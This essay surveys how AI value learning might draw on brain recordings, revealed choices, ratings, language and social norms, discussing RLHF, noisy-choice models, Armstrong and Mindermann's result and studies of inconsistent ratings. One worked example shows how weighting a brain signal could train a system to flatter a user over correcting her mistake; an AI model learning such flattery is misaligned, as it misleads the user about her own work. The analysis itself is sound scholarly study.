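A shared reaction that occurs in each person's brain and seems to depend little on age or education fits the individualist view. People might share it because they inherited similar emotional responses or because they grew up watching similar films, and this experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The forecasts also give little support to the social view. A film's online popularity is the sum of individual preferences, and it does not show what standards film-makers use to judge a documentary.

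The shared reaction is a poor guide to what a particular person values. Medial prefrontal activity did not help to forecast the crowd's behaviour, but it did help to predict what each individual chose. A viewer may like the look of a film and then remember that its director once cheated a friend of hers. That second thought is part of her response that does not generalise to other people, and it may reveal more about her values than her first reaction. Similarly, the smoker in Lewis's example might react strongly to a cigarette, as many smokers would, while wishing that she did not want it.

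### Norms in the brain

Some researchers think that neurons in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex encode the value of social principles such as fairness the same way they encode the value of food and money. Messimeris and colleagues contrast this "extended common neural currency" hypothesis with the possibility that a separate population of neurons handles social choices.

In a 2013 experiment, Christian Ruff, Giuseppe Ugazio and Ernst Fehr altered brain activity in people deciding whether to follow a norm. Participants chose how much money to share with another person, who in some rounds could punish them for giving too little. The researchers passed a weak current through the scalp to make part of the right prefrontal cortex more or less excitable. When it was more excitable, people gave more under the threat of punishment but less when nobody could punish them. When it was less excitable,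 the opposite happened. The stimulation did not change their beliefs about what was fair or how much punishment to expect.

This finding supports the individualist's distinction between knowing a norm and being moved by it, which Hume's knave also illustrates. It also suggests that brain measurements might one day help distinguish a diner who tips out of generosity from one who tips to avoid disapproval. But the current changed how closely people followed a norm of fair sharing, not what the norm required. To find out what the norm requires, a researcher would still have to study how people share money and what they expect of each other.

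### Training AI systems on brain activity

In 2024 Patrick Mineault and colleagues proposed several ways to use neuroscience to make AI safer. One was to infer the brain's reward functions, the quantities that its learning tends to increase. The dispute over value signals shows how hard it would be to distinguish such a function from activity that merely accompanies choice.

In *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Donoso (2026) makes a broader case for training AI systems on brain data. Donoso, who works at the Swiss company Ouroboros Neurotechnologies, argues that because every voluntary action originates in the brain, a person's observable actions are a "subset or projection" of their brain activity. Text and ratings record actions, so they leave out much of what produced those actions, including hesitation, confidence and the alternatives the person considered. Brain recordings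 are also incomplete, but they may capture some of this missing information.

One of Donoso's proposals would add a brain signal to the usual method of training on ratings. The system would learn to produce answers with a high total:

total = predicted rating + α × brain signal − β × departure from the original model

The brain signal would come from regions that researchers associate with valuation, and α determines its weight. The last term keeps the system from changing too much.

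Suppose a woman reads two comments on her business plan. One flatters her, and the other points out a mistake. She rates the flattery 0.5 and the correction 0.7, but her brain signal is 0.9 for the flattery and 0.3 for the correction. If the two comments depart equally from the original model, the system learns to correct her when α is zero. When α is 0.5, the flattery scores 0.95 and the correction 0.85, so it learns to flatter her. Whoever chooses α is deciding whether her considered rating or her immediate reaction is the better guide to what she values, and can't settle that from the brain data. Donoso also suggests using signs of confidence to give some ratings more weight than others. This seems safer, since the ratings would still determine which comment counts as the one she prefers.

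Donoso's argument that actions are projections of brain activity overlooks content externalism. The finger movements that type a sentence begin in the brain. But if Vera and Thea each typed "Hospitals should respect consent" with the same finger movements, their sentences would still mean different things on Burge's account. Someone with a perfect scan of Vera's brain could therefore predict every letter she typed without knowing which of the two meanings her sentence had.

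Donoso could answer that researchers should also scan the doctors and lawyers in Vera's country. Enough scans might show how a community uses the word. But the machine would also need information about who belongs to the community and whose usage the others defer to, and it would then be using the scans as evidence about a shared practice. This objection doesn't undermine Donoso's practical proposal, which is to add brain data to text and ratings, not to replace them. It does refute the idea that a complete record of a person's brain would contain everything that person's words contain.

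Experiments with brain feedback are at an early stage. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025), Santaniello, Russell and colleagues recruited 25 people to wear a headband that uses near-infrared light to detect changes in blood flow at the front of the brain. The participants watched or controlled a simulated robot arm, a lunar lander or the bird in a video game. The researchers trained programs to tell from the blood flow how well the arm, lander or bird was doing. With two classes, good and bad, the average F1 score was 67 per cent, against 50 for guessing. An F1 score combines how often a program is right when it reports a case with how many of the real cases it finds. With three classes, the average was 46 per cent, against 33 for guessing.

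These scores are for new recordings of people whose data the programs were trained on. On people outside the training data, the two-class programs scored between 44 and 54 per cent, about the same as guessing. Further training on a fifth of a new person's data raised the scores to between 52 and 57 per cent.

A follow-up, *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026), used brain recordings from 21 people to help a simulated robot learn to pick up a cube. The robot learned faster when the brain signal adjusted its estimates of how good each action was, and slightly faster when the signal affected which past experiences it learned from. Adding the signal to the robot's reward made little or no difference. Donoso's formula also adds a brain signal to the reward, but this result is at most weak evidence against the proposal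 because a robot arm and a chatbot are so different.

Neither study measured what the participants valued. The researchers labelled each action good or bad by comparing it with what near-optimal programs would have done, and they acknowledge that participants may have judged differently. A crash of the lander would have been labelled "bad" even if the participant had enjoyed watching it. This method works for picking up a cube because the researchers already know what success is, but no near-optimal program can supply the right label for examining a patient who says nothing.

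### When brain data can inform judgements of welfare

Zhu proposes four conditions for using brain data to support a claim that a policy would make people better off. First, the measurement must track what researchers say it tracks, across different tasks and people. The near-infrared programs do not yet meet this condition because they fail on new people. Second, the model of how people decide must be specific enough for the data to rule out rival models with different implications for welfare. Third, anyone who draws a conclusion about welfare must state and defend their standard of welfare. Fourth, they must explain how institutions would use the evidence, including how they would protect privacy and treat people fairly.

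Two theories of smoking illustrate what brain data could contribute. In one, smokers follow a consistent plan that takes future consequences into account. In the other, cues such as the sight of a lighter trigger smoking that goes against their longer-term aims. Both theories can fit the same purchases and the same stated wish to stop. Zhu shows that brain data could distinguish the theories if they predict different brain signals for the same choices, and if certain assumptions hold about how the measurements relate to those signals. Existing studies of young smokers do not satisfy these assumptions.

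Even if researchers confirmed the second theory, they would still have to decide what counts as better for the smoker. Zhu represents the value that drives her choice as a mixture:

value that drives the choice = λ × long-run value + (1 − λ) × short-run value

Here λ is the weight of her long-run aims, and a cue can lower it. In a made-up example, smoking a cigarette has a long-run value of −3 and a short-run value of 2, and not smoking is worth zero. Without a cue, λ is 0.8, the mixture of the two values is −2, and she does not smoke. When she sees a lighter, λ drops to 0.3, the mixture rises to 0.5, and she smokes. A policy that removed the cue would leave her 3 units better off by the long-run standard and 2 units worse off by the short-run standard.

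Zhu proves that no brain scan or record of the smoker's choices can determine which standard of welfare is right. The standard appears only in the formula that an evaluator uses to score a policy. It doesn't affect her actions or brain signals, so the data would be the same whichever standard was correct. An individualist may reply that the right standard is the one the smoker endorses, but evidence that she endorses her long-run aims could not show that her endorsement should count for more than her craving.

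Zhu applies the same reasoning to AI systems trained on people's ratings. The reward in such a system is a quantity in a computation, just as accumbens activity is a quantity in a brain. A developer who treats the reward as a measure of what is good for users has to argue for that separately.

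## Using choices, ratings and stated preferences as evidence

Neuroscientists use choices to find value signals in the brain, and developers use choices between answers to train chatbots. Both have to infer how much someone wanted an option from the fact that they picked it. Economists' standard method is revealed preference, which infers a ranking of options from what someone chooses. The American economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in 1938. If a shopper can afford either pears or plums and buys pears, she reveals a preference for pears. If her choices are consistent enough, an economist can represent them with a utility function, *u*, that gives the highest number to whatever she would choose.

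### The noisy-choice model

A strict ranking cannot describe someone who buys pears on most days and plums on others. AI researchers therefore usually assume that people tend to choose what they prefer but sometimes slip. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common version, called Boltzmann rationality:

P(*a*) = exp(β*u*(*a*)) / Σ exp(β*u*)

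P(*a*) is the probability that the person chooses option *a*, and the sum covers all the options. β measures how reliably the person picks options with higher utility. When β is zero the choice is random, and when β is very large the person almost always picks the best option.

In inverse reinforcement learning, a system observes what someone does and looks for the utility function *u* that best explains it. Training a chatbot on ratings uses the same formula. A separate program learns to score the chatbot's answers from people's comparisons of them, and the developer trains the chatbot to score well.

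Suppose that Marta, an office worker, can either stay late (A) or leave on time (B), and that she stays on 73 per cent of evenings. With two options, the formula becomes:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(*u*(A) − *u*(B))))

This equals 0.73 when β(*u*(A) − *u*(B)) is about 1. If β is 1, staying late is worth 1 more to Marta than leaving. She may simply enjoy the work. But she may also dislike staying late, at −0.5, and gain 1.5 by avoiding her manager's disapproval. Or β may be −1, which would mean that she tends to pick whatever she wants less:

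| Reading | β | What makes up the gap | How often she would stay if nobody knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| She enjoys the work | 1 | A private liking of 1 | 73% |
| She fears disapproval | 1 | A private dislike of −0.5, plus 1.5 for avoiding disapproval | 38% |
| She tends to pick what she wants less | −1 | A private dislike of −1 | 73% |

Depending on the case, an AI assistant planning Marta's week might find her more evening work, ask her manager to stop noticing who leaves first, or try to send her home.

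The designer could test the second reading by observing Marta when she works from home and nobody can see her hours. If she then stayed at her desk on only 38 per cent of evenings, fear of disapproval would be a good explanation for her late evenings at the office, although she might be wrong about what her colleagues think. The test could not distinguish the first reading from the third, because both predict that she would stay at her desk on 73 per cent of evenings.

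### Choosing against one's own interests

In his essay *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen criticised how economists infer people's preferences and interests from their choices. If whatever a person chooses counts as what she prefers, and what she prefers counts as being in her interest, then everyone is self-interested by definition, and only inconsistent choices could count against the theory. Even a woman who gives away her savings is merely acting on her preference for giving.

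Sen distinguished two ways of caring about other people. Someone who acts to stop torture because the thought of it makes her feel sick acts from sympathy, since other people's suffering makes her own life worse. If the thought does not make her feel worse but she acts because she thinks torture is wrong, she acts from commitment. She may then knowingly choose an option that is worse for her, so her choices are a poor guide to her welfare.

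Sen illustrated this with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first complains that he would have taken the small one. The second replies that the first has no reason to complain, since he got the small one. Sen observed that this reply works only if the first boy would have chosen the small apple out of sympathy. If he would have chosen it out of commitment, he may well have wanted the large one.

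A fourth explanation for Marta's late evenings is commitment. She may dislike staying late, at −0.5, but put a weight of 1.5 on not leaving her share of the work to her colleagues. She would then stay on 73 per cent of evenings even if nobody knew, just as she would if she enjoyed it. A system could therefore predict her behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about whether late evenings are good for her. Her commitment also fits the moderate social view, because her share depends on how the office divides its work. An individualist can answer that her willingness to do her share is still a fact about her.

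Sen's remedy was to let people rank their own rankings. Marta might have one ranking of her evenings that reflects her comfort, act on another, and wish she acted on a third. A record of her evenings can at best reveal the ranking she acted on. Armstrong's plan to build a utility function similarly used preferences about preferences.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the third reading of Marta's behaviour, which looks like a mathematical trick, is an instance of a general problem. They modelled a person as a reward function, *R*, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, *p*, which turns those scores into behaviour, π. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and error. An observer who knew exactly what Marta would do in every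 situation would still have to find a *p* and an *R* such that *p*(*R*) = π.

Any reward function can fit Marta's behaviour, because some planner ignores that function and produces the behaviour anyway. More observation cannot help, since the observer already knows everything she would do. Armstrong and Mindermann also showed that a machine could not guarantee a small loss by acting cautiously. Whatever it did, its loss would be at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits her behaviour.

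When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Some absurd pairs are very simple by this measure. In one, Marta wants nothing and her planner just produces her behaviour. In another, all she wants is to do exactly what she does. Every pair that fits also has an opposite that fits:

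−*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π

Here −*p* is a planner that responds to any reward function as *p* would respond to the negative of that function. The reversed pair needs only a slightly longer program than the original.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjectured that a sensible pair would be more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which parts of people's behaviour are mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible pair would have to treat this as an error, state its size and explain why it seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. But this detail does not show that a simpler explanation exists. If people's behaviour comes from goals and a limited set of errors, a program that describes those might be the shortest way to generate it.

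The reversed pair is still a problem even if the conjecture is false. Suppose reversing the signs adds five bits to the program. A common version of Occam's razor halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit, so the reversed reading would be 1/32 as probable as the original. No observation could lower that ratio, because both readings predict the same behaviour. Even if these were the only two readings, a machine that acted on the likelier one would have about a 3 per cent chance of pursuing the opposite of what people want.

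### Extra assumptions and extra data

Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that a system needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as reasonable behaviour, which it cannot get from observation alone. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what another person wants. Researchers add one such assumption to the noisy-choice model when they require β to be positive. This rules out the reversed reading of Marta, but the model still treats all her mistakes as random, and many human mistakes are systematic.

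Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people are resource-rational, meaning that they make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. Acting from habit, for instance, saves the effort of planning. A system built on this assumption would give more weight to decisions people had thought about for longer, and would not interpret them as aiming for the worst outcome. The assumption is reasonable and might exclude many absurd interpretations of behaviour. But behaviour alone cannot establish it, so it is one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann said were necessary.

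A system might instead learn people's biases from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) reports tests of this idea, including an easy case in which the system first saw behaviour in tasks where it knew the reward. Learning the biases helped a little, but it required a neural network to do the planning, which reduced accuracy by far more than learning the biases improved it. An exact model of a rational planner did better even if it was slightly wrong about people. Nobody knows a real person's reward function, so the experiments in *Human irrationality* (2021) used simulated people. If experimenters had asked real people to report their rewards, they might never have discovered that the reports were biased.

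Marta could also tell the system that she stays late because her manager notices who leaves first. A designer should use this information, but speaking is behaviour too, so the theorem still applies, and the system has to assume that Marta is roughly right about herself. Armstrong and Mindermann caution that people overlook their own biases, and that the order of questions can affect how they judge their own values. In a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, people disagreed about which choices in a well-known puzzle were rational, and some changed their minds when they heard an argument for the other side.

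Combining several kinds of data should help most when each kind goes wrong in a different way. Marta might exaggerate her fear of the manager to a friend, but that would not affect how late she works at home. If her remark and her evenings at home both suggest that she disapproves, the designer can be more confident that she does.

Evidence about how people reach their decisions can help too. In an example of Armstrong and Mindermann's, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice matches his bet. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. These opposite motives lead to the same move. Anyone who could follow her reasoning would know which motive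 she had, so neural data might further narrow down what she wants, if researchers knew which activity represented the cards and which represented Bob.

A system can also infer values from other values. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of Miriam, who wants a flu vaccination because she wants to avoid flu. On his account, if vaccination has no value in itself, its value to her is the difference it makes to her expected outcome. With made-up numbers, suppose that flu is worth −50 to her, that avoiding it is worth zero, and that vaccination lowers her risk from 10 to 4 per cent:

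value of vaccination = (0.04 × −50) − (0.10 × −50) = 3

A system that recorded only the 3 would keep arranging vaccinations for Miriam even if she became immune. If it had also recorded her reason, it would stop, and it could predict how she would feel about things she has never had to make a choice about, such as a new disease. But this method works only if the system has correctly identified the more basic value, so it cannot solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by itself.

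### Preferences that form when someone asks

The discussion so far has assumed that people have preferences and that the difficulty is working out what they are. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people who rate chatbot answers often have no settled preference to report. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on ratings.) They draw on about sixty years of research into surveys and decisions. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who were asked the same political question months apart gave almost random answers. Later experiments found that people may choose one option but rate the other higher, and that they choose differently when a "90% survival rate" is described as a "10% mortality rate".

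Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar inconsistencies in two collections of ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. PRISM covers 1,500 people in 75 countries and answers from 21 AI models, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful various requests to an AI system are. They found pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated on a 100-point scale. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20 per cent of the pairs from PRISM and 36 per cent from PluriHarms.

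In 44 of the PRISM cases, the two items were identical. The researchers judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of these. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In another 14 cases, the person seemed to have constructed a preference on the spot. Someone rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. These 44 cases can't show how common such ratings are overall, because the researchers had selected them for being inconsistent.

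The wording of a request also affected ratings. One person gave the maximum harm rating of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing. Among pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 71 per cent of ratings differed by 15 points or less, but 17 per cent differed by more than 30. This part of the study used only seven pairs, three of them equivalent, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

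These inconsistencies may matter because they don't seem to average out. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings averaging 13.2 points higher than the other half's. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Part of the difference in ratings may arise because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether removing inconsistent raters would produce better AI systems.

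Their findings also affect how a designer should interpret Marta's 73 per cent. She may have no steady preference, and may stay whenever someone describes the work as helping the team and leave whenever someone calls it overtime. The noisy-choice model would still attribute the figure to a steady preference and occasional slips. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A in 75 per cent of contexts can be said to have a weak preference for A if the variation comes from weighing real considerations differently. They object to saying this when the variation comes from wording or from the lack of any opinion.

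Some ratings are useful evidence, because people often have clear preferences between a good answer and a bad one. A preference is more likely to be real if it lasts over time, stays the same when the question is reworded, predicts what the person does and fits their related attitudes. A designer can check the first two by repeating or rewording a few questions.

An individualist can accept all this and still hold that lasting values are in people's heads, even though many preferences are not. Someone who values both balance and frankness may construct different judgements about the same answer because she cares about both. On this view, though, a single rating is weak evidence of either value.

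### Preferences and the standards of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that even perfectly stable preferences would be the wrong target for an AI system. A preference only ranks one thing above another. Someone may prefer a film because it is beautiful or because it is funny, and a system given only the ranking can't predict which other films she would like. Her reasons involve thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that people evaluate their options under such concepts, weigh the results against each other as far as they can, and then decide. On this account, people's preferences result from their values.

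They also doubt that a utility function can represent everything people care about. One of their examples is a choice between living in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. A person may prefer neither option and still not be indifferent between them. If she were indifferent, a slightly higher income in one country should make her prefer that country, but it may not. Preferences also adapt to circumstances, so people who live under oppression may stop wanting what they cannot have. A system that satisfied such preferences could help keep the oppression going.

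Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, and that everyone with a stake in a system help negotiate its standards. In their view, a good general-purpose assistant would recognise that it might be wrong about what its user wants. It would help her understand hard choices but leave them to her, and it would avoid manipulating her or harming other people. They argue that developers already train chatbots on such standards but call them preferences. A rater who judges whether an answer is harmless is applying a standard, not saying what she would enjoy. Even if most users would enjoy a chatbot that could produce copyrighted stories, this would not show that they thought it should produce them.

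This proposal bases an AI system's conduct on a shared practice, but it is compatible with either view of what values are. A strong individualist could believe that Marta's values are entirely in her brain and still want her assistant to behave as a good assistant should. Similarly, people expect a doctor to follow medical standards, wherever they think a patient's values reside.

Preferences also have much in their favor. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept them as a guide for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to trade cost against quality. Preferences can protect people from others who claim to know what is good for them. The standards of a role may be unjust, and a person's refusal to accept them may be the first sign of this. The proposal also depends on preferences, since stakeholders can agree on standards only by saying which ones they would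 accept. Their answers could be as inconsistent as other ratings, but they would address how the system should behave, which is what the developer needs to know.

### Finding several value systems in one society

If people's values differ, averaging their choices may produce a set of priorities that nobody has. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025), Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues try to avoid this by sorting people into groups.

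Their method starts with a list of values. Each person compares pairs of options, saying which option serves each value better and which one they prefer overall. From the first kind of comparison, the system learns to score every option on every value, and it uses the same scores for everyone. From the second, it learns how much weight each group gives to each value. It assigns people to groups so that the weights fit their choices as well as possible, while keeping the groups distinct. An option's total for a group is:

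total = (weight of value 1 × score on value 1) + (weight of value 2 × score on value 2) + …

The weights add up to 1. The noisy-choice model, with β set to 1, then turns the difference between two totals into the probability that a member of the group prefers one option to the other.

In a made-up example with two train journeys, the slow train scores 3 for thrift and 1 for comfort, and the fast train scores 1 for thrift and 2 for comfort:

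| | Weight of thrift | Weight of comfort | Slow train's total | Fast train's total | Probability of preferring the slow train |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 75% |
| Group 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 40% |
| Average of the two | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1.9 | 1.55 | 59% |

A system that used the average weights would recommend the slow train to everyone, although the second group tends to prefer the fast one. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues applied their method to real data about choices between train journeys. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) presents a related method that learns individuals' weights from sequences of actions as well as from comparisons. The researchers tested it in simulations of firefighting and of choosing routes through a road network based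 on Shanghai's.

These methods combine the individualist and social views. The weights describe individuals or groups, but the meaning of each value belongs to the society. The researchers assume that people in a society largely agree on what serves each value. They can partly check this by calculating how often the shared scores match people's own comparisons, and a low figure would show that the agreement does not exist. For example, if the system pooled data from Vera's and Thea's countries, a single score for respecting consent would fit badly whenever a patient said nothing.

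Other assumptions are harder to check. Someone has to supply the list of values, and the method cannot detect any that are missing. A weighted sum implies that enough of one value can always make up for a loss of another, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny. The method also treats the weights as a description of what people value, when they may partly reflect people's circumstances. Passengers who always take the cheapest train may do so because they have little money. The clustering would group them with wealthy passengers who value thrift, and a system that relied on it might keep offering all of them cheap trains.

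### What preference datasets contain

Most AI systems learn from much less carefully structured data. Each entry in a typical preference dataset contains a request, two answers and a mark showing which answer the rater chose. In a review of 94 papers on value alignment, Smart and colleagues examined how researchers use such data. The review shows how little researchers report about where the preferences came from, though it does not analyse the datasets themselves.

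Only 29 of the 94 papers reported how many people had rated the answers. The number was usually below 100, though one paper used 13,000 raters. About 91 per cent of the papers did not specify whose values the system should follow, and 53 per cent treated values as fixed. The reviewers agreed about 80 per cent of the time on whether a paper specified whose values it meant, but only about half the time on whether it treated values as fixed, so the 53 per cent figure is unreliable. Unusually, one well-known OpenAI paper stated that its method aligned the model with the preferences of a specific group, mostly the company's labellers and researchers, and not with human values in general.

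Some datasets record the choices of AI models instead of people. Smart and colleagues found that many researchers replace human raters with AI models because people are slow, expensive or inconsistent. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) describes four widely used datasets, three labelled by people and one, UltraFeedback, labelled by OpenAI's model GPT-4. GPT-4's labels may resemble what people would have chosen, but only a comparison with people's choices could show this.

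The human datasets also focus on values that someone chose in advance. HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic, concerns helpfulness and harmlessness. PKU-SafeRLHF concerns safety and harmlessness, and HelpSteer2 includes separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. A rater who cares most about loyalty or tradition has no direct way to express that in any of these datasets. If a system trained on such data is helpful and harmless, that is not evidence that people care most about those values.

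The ratings may not measure the same thing from one rater to the next. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, and a third may want practical steps. Each could answer consistently, so repeating the questions would not expose the problem. To the developer, the three would seem to disagree about which answer is better, though they may differ only about what "helpful" means.

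## Using language as evidence

Language can record people's reasons for a choice, which the choice alone leaves out. If one of the raters judging "helpful" answers had written "accurate, but cold", the developer would have known what she was looking for. Language can also distinguish between different judgments of the same act. When a teacher fails a student, colleagues might call it strict, harsh or cruel. "Strict" may be praise, "harsh" suggests that the teacher went too far, and "cruel" suggests indifference to the student's distress. People can also talk about things they never get to choose, such as how they wish their parents had treated them.

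### Words that describe and evaluate at once

"Cruel" is a thick concept because it both describes and evaluates an act. "Wrong" is thin because it condemns an act while giving almost no information about it. The British philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the label "thick" in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, he thought that facts about the world guide how people apply such concepts, and that the concepts often give people reasons to act.

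Someone who calls an act cruel therefore reveals something about the act and something about her values. A designer might hope to separate the two by listing the neutral facts that make an act cruel and recording disapproval as a separate item. An argument that John McDowell published in 1981, and that Williams also defended, implies that this would fail:

1. If "cruel" meant a neutral description plus disapproval, someone could learn which acts to call cruel from the description alone, without understanding why people disapprove of them.
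2. Nobody could apply the word correctly to new cases in this way.
3. "Cruel" therefore does not divide into a neutral description and disapproval.

An outsider who studied acts that English speakers call cruel would be wrong to conclude that the word means causing pain. Dentists cause pain and are not usually cruel, while reading a shy boy's diary aloud to his class is cruel, though nobody touches him. The outsider could add conditions about consent, purpose and humiliation, but new cases might require more. McDowell's followers believe that cruel acts have nothing in common except being bad in a particular way, so a person who could not see what was bad about the old cases would not recognise a new one.

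R. M. Hare, another British philosopher, rejected the second premise. He pointed out that people can say a word like "chaste" in a certain tone, or put it in quotation marks, to describe someone without praising them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, Hare thought an outsider could predict what insiders would say by observing how new cases resemble old ones. McDowell's followers answer that the relevant resemblances are themselves evaluative, which Hare denied.

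Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka gave a better reply, which attacks the first premise. On their analysis, calling a distribution of goods "just" means that it is good and that it has certain unspecified properties that make any distribution that has them good. Similarly, "cruel" could mean that an act is bad because of something about how it treats another's suffering. Description and evaluation would then be separate parts of the meaning, but an outsider still couldn't apply the word, because working out which features make an act bad takes moral judgement.

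Philosophers disagree about what thick concepts consist of, but McDowell's argument and Elstein and Hurka's reply both suggest that a list of neutral features is a poor substitute for the word "cruel". A designer therefore has good reason to keep people's own evaluative words in the data.

Understanding a thick concept does not require accepting it. Williams thought an anthropologist had to grasp a community's evaluative outlook in imagination but did not have to share it. Many people know what their grandparents would have called "lewd" but reject the sexual morality behind the word. A system trained on old novels might learn to apply "lewd" correctly, but that would not show that today's readers condemn whatever the word covers. Hume's knave, who understands justice without caring about it, shows that someone can understand a value without holding it even when nobody rejects the word for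 it.

If a language model applied "cruel" correctly to new cases, its success would show that text contains enough information to predict how people use the word. That would not refute McDowell, because the model learned the word from text full of people's evaluations. Although it has never felt sorry for anyone, it is hardly the outsider in his argument. Its success would also leave open whether the information is neutral and whether the model cares about cruelty.

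### How language might form values

Text would be even better evidence if people had acquired their values largely through language. Beren Millidge, who has studied both neuroscience and machine learning, proposed in 2023 that they do. His hypothesis has five steps:

1. Food, water, shelter and other innate rewards train people's basic behaviour. Once people have enough of these, innate rewards become infrequent and leave many decisions open, such as whether to become a nurse or join a protest.
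2. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, builds a model of the world by learning to predict experience, much as a language model learns to predict text. Because people talk so much about what is fair, brave or shameful, this model comes to include concepts of those values.
3. The brain learns to treat these concepts as good or bad. Praise and blame help to teach it, and so does hearing the concepts alongside words such as "right", which already have good associations.
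4. When innate rewards give no guidance, a person asks what she *should* do. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, produces a plan that fits her concept of what she should do, or a more specific value such as loyalty.
5. The cortex also influences the reward signals that train it. Pursuing a value can then become rewarding in itself, and thinking in accordance with it can become a habit.

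In the third step, Millidge compares concepts to points in a space, where concepts that people often mention together lie close to each other. The brain's estimate of how good something is spreads to its neighbours. A simple version of the idea is:

new value of Y = old value of Y + *k* × (value of X − old value of Y)

Here *k* is the fraction of the distance from concept Y to concept X that Y moves in one round of repetition. Suppose a voter values "freedom" at 0.9 and "low taxes" at 0.1, and a campaign keeps mentioning them together. If *k* is 0.25, the voter's valuation of low taxes rises to 0.3 after one round and about 0.71 after five, without anyone offering an argument. Millidge thinks that much propaganda works this way. If he is right, a large body of text can contain a strong association between two ideas because someone kept repeating it, rather than because people considered it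 and agreed.

His hypothesis is a moderate form of individualism, in which values are in each person's brain but most of their content comes from the surrounding culture. It explains what causes people's values and how they work, so it does not answer Burge's argument, which still applies to Vera and Thea.

Millidge warns that the hypothesis goes well beyond the evidence and is "almost certainly incorrect in many aspects". He cites studies in which language models and language areas of the brain represented words similarly, which lends some support to the second step. The last two steps, in which verbal concepts direct planning and then become rewarding in themselves, are the most speculative. His claim that values come *primarily* from language is also doubtful, because the twin studies suggest that genes matter too, and children learn a great deal from how others treat them before they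 can follow a moral discussion.

If the hypothesis is roughly correct, training a model on human writing should give it concepts of value similar to people's. Millidge expected this to be the easiest part of alignment, and thought it would be harder to make a system pursue those concepts and keep pursuing them under pressure. Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, reached a similar conclusion from a more social starting point. They treat morality as something a society constructs, and argue that a model trained on text that faithfully represents the society has already grasped its morality, even before developers adjust the model with ratings.

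### How well language models predict moral judgements

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models predict people's judgements of everyday behaviour. They used ratings from 555 Americans of how appropriate a behaviour is in a given situation, such as crying on a bus. Each person rated 50 of 555 such combinations from 0 to 9, and the models predicted the average ratings. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 came closer to the averages than any participant did. Three later models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, did better than 96 to 98.7 per cent of participants.

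The comparison favours the models, because the researchers asked the models to estimate the average rating but asked people for their own ratings. A participant who sincerely approves of dancing in church would count as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues reply that a rating of appropriateness is less a personal preference than an estimate of a shared standard. This is plausible for table manners and job interviews but would be much less plausible for slavery, since Benjamin Lay was not trying to estimate what other colonists thought when he condemned it.

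GPT-4.5 also made some strange mistakes. It predicted a rating of 3.02 for waving to a friend in one's own room, which people rated 7.72, and 2.73 for reading in church, which people rated 6.43. Perhaps these acts are so ordinary that hardly anyone writes about whether they are acceptable.

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 75 model configurations on moral dilemmas and found that larger models tended to match human preferences more closely, though size accounted for only about half of the variation.

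## Using social norms and sanctions as evidence

People seldom write about some rules, such as rules about reading in church, but an observer can still look for them in what people do and how others react. For example, Marta's office may have a social norm of staying until the manager leaves, and an AI assistant would plan her week better if it took that norm into account.

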